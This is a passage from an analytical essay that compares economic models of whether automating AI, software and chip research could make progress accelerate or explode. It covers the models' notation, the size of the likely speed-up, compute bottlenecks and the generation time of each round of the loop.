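They use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 around this median and estimate about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation.

The result depends on the reduction from 4 to 3 for experimental compute. If compute and researchers had grown at equal rates, this reduction would imply a κ of 0.25, not 0.5. Halving 4 instead and applying the remaining adjustments in proportion gives about 0.8, so progress would slow down. The smaller reduction is defensible if only experiments near the size of the largest models matter, since rising compute did little to increase their number. The same dispute over frontier experiments makes the elasticity of substitution hard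 to estimate.

The symbols in these papers are easy to confuse. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses r for 1 + λ − |φ|, the exponent on software in the equation for software's yearly increase. His r is above 1 exactly when Chan and colleagues' ratio is above 1, but the two numbers usually differ. For example, Davidson and Houlden's median values give 1.2 for the ratio and 1.05 for Ord's r.

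| Source | Condition for acceleration in its own symbols | Same condition in the notation used here | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and Houlden | λα/β > 1 | α·(1−κ)·r_S > 1 | 1.2 |
| Chan and colleagues | λ/β > 1 | r_S > 1, with α = 1 and κ = 0 | 1.2 to 1.9 |
| Ord | 1 + λ − β > 1 | r_S > 1, with α = 1 and κ = 0 | none |
| Cunningham and colleagues | product of three elasticities > 1 | α·r_S × AI's share of research spending > 1 | about 0.6 at 9% a point |

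In all four papers, β or its equivalent measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as |φ| does here. Davidson and Houlden's α is the exponent on research labour, 1−κ. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate is lower partly because it describes today's partly automated research, whereas those of Davidson and Houlden and of Chan and colleagues describe research after full automation.

### A large speed-up without acceleration

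Progress can be very fast even if the condition fails, because automating research also gives a one-off increase in labour. Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. With λ = 0.6 and κ = 0.5, thirty times as many researchers make software progress 2.8 times as fast, and the faster thinking multiplies this by 5.5, for a total speed-up of 15. Surveys and other methods gave them estimates from 5 to more than 400, and they settled on a range of 2 to 32.

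The same calculation gives a 26-fold speed-up if κ is 0.4 and a sixfold one if κ is 0.67. If α is 1 and r_S is about 1, as in the OpenAI figures, the condition fails in both cases, so progress slows from the first day after automation. But in the first year, software would improve by as much as it would in about nine years at the old pace if κ is 0.4, or in about three years if κ is 0.67. A product below 1 should therefore not reassure a government worried about rapid change.

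These figures assume a sudden change, but companies are automating research gradually. Earlier AI systems would already have found some of the easier improvements, so the jump on reaching full automation would be smaller. Davidson and Houlden also modelled gradual automation, and still gave about a 60% chance that AI would make more than three years of overall progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

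### Automating chip research and the rest of the economy

Software is only one of the feedback loops. In the model that Davidson and colleagues presented in April 2025, AI can also do research on chips and on general technology, and can produce ordinary goods, which pays for more chips. Let f be the share of tasks that AI does in each area. Growth becomes explosive, meaning that it heads towards infinity in finite time, if:

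0.5·f_A + f_Y + f_S + 5·f_h > 1

Here f_A is the automated share of general technology research, f_Y of goods production, f_S of software research and f_h of chip research. The weight on each kind of research is that field's r, except that for general technology r is divided by labour's share of income, giving 0.32/0.6, or about 0.5. The weight on goods production comes from the loop in which output pays for more machines and chips.

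| Area | Weight | Share AI would have to automate if it automated nothing else |
|---|---|---|
| Chip research | 5 | more than 20% |
| Software research | 1 | all of it, which only reaches the threshold |
| Goods production | 1 | all of it, which only reaches the threshold |
| General technology research | 0.5 | even full automation is not enough |

Automating a fifth of chip research counts as much as automating all of software research. If AI did the same share of tasks everywhere, 13% would be enough, but with no automation of chip research, it would have to do 40% everywhere else. A company or government trying to strengthen the feedback should therefore look first at chip research, if automating another percentage point costs about the same there as elsewhere. It may cost much more, since some chip research happens in factories and laboratories, where AI agents can't yet do most of the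 work.

The weight of 5 also depends on how chip quality, h, enters the model. AI labour is S·c·h, where c is the number of chips. The slides' equation for c also multiplies spending on chips by h, so a better design gives buyers more chips as well as better ones. Taken literally, that equation makes AI labour depend on h squared, and the weight on chip research should be 10. The published condition counts h once, which makes more sense because a buyer gets 1% more computing per dollar if chips become 1% better at the same price.

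In a simulation from their April 2026 working paper, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research, with 5% automation in other sectors, led to a singularity, meaning infinite growth, within six years. This combination is also explosive under the 2025 condition. Software contributes 1, chip research 0.25, and the other two areas together 0.075, for a total of about 1.3.

The 2025 equations leave out compute for experiments. If it is added to software research with an exponent of κ and paid for out of economic output, the strength of the feedback in this example falls, by a rough calculation, from about 1.3 to 1.06 when κ is 0.4. When κ is 0.67, it falls to 0.9 and growth would no longer be explosive. The 2026 paper concludes that bottlenecks do not overturn its result if automation advances fast enough. For that to happen, AI would also have to take over more tasks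 in other sectors, instead of staying at 5%.

### Slow chips, money and power

The automation condition shows whether growth eventually accelerates, but not how soon. Suppose AI does 30% of chip research and nothing else changes. The chip term is 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, well above the threshold. But with GATE's default values per researcher, each doubling of chip quality makes chip progress only about 3% faster. Chip progress would take about 22 years to become a third faster.

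Factories add to the delay, which is partly why Chan and colleagues focus on software. Davidson and colleagues simplify their condition by assuming that all capital wears out and is replaced each period, so the entire stock of chips benefits from a new design at once.

Cunningham and colleagues also extend their condition to economic loops, in which AI revenue or national output pays for more compute and data. If a company's training compute grows in line with its revenue, the revenue loop alone sustains acceleration when each extra index point raises revenue by more than about 15%. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year while the best index score has risen about 14 points a year, so revenue has grown about 8% per point. Some of that growth came from wider adoption of existing models, so the effect of capability alone is probably smaller. But investors provide much of the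 companies' money, and they may respond to better models before customers do.

Limited power, limited capital and local opposition may stop companies from turning the money into computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Such limits weaken the economic loops most, though a shortage of chips could slow software research too.

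The history of farming is a reason for some caution. Tractors produced more food, which supported more people, who designed better tractors, yet growth did not explode. Davidson and colleagues make this comparison and suggest that diminishing returns were one reason. They think diminishing returns are weaker in software and chips, but acknowledge that their model doesn't cover every limit.

### How long each round of the loop takes

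All these equations treat feedback as instant, but a company has to train and deploy a better model before it can help with research. Ord calls the time for one round of this loop the generation time. He proves that capability can't become infinite in finite time unless the generation time falls towards zero quickly enough. If each round took at least a month, capability could still grow faster than any exponential, but it would always remain finite.

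The delay matters well before growth gets that extreme. At ten times today's pace in Chan and colleagues' calculation, software would double about every two weeks. A training run of three months, a typical length for a leading model today, would last six to seven doublings, so the software available at the end would be about a hundred times more efficient than the software used to start it. Companies could shorten the runs or keep improving an existing model instead of starting again. But the calculation assumes that each software improvement makes AI researchers more productive immediately, and most improvements that require retraining would take much longer to do so.

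Running more AI researchers can't remove all such delays, because some problems must be solved in sequence. Chan and colleagues also point out that economists have tested these research equations against growth of a few per cent a year. A formula that fits those data may not describe a workforce that grows a hundredfold in months.

Physical limits eventually lower the exponents. Davidson and Houlden assume that software could become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient after AI takes over research, a range they admit involves a good deal of guesswork. In their model, returns to research fall steadily with each doubling of efficiency and reach zero at the limit. Starting from their median of 1.2, returns fall below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings, and progress slows from then on.

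Ord expects a similar pattern for a different reason. In the scenario he considers most plausible, automation first shortens the generation time, so growth speeds up. The generation time then reaches a minimum, and growth continues at a fast but steady exponential rate. Finally, capability approaches a ceiling and levels off. The ceiling could come from the hardware, the training data or the type of algorithm, so it might be far below the highest intelligence that physics allows.
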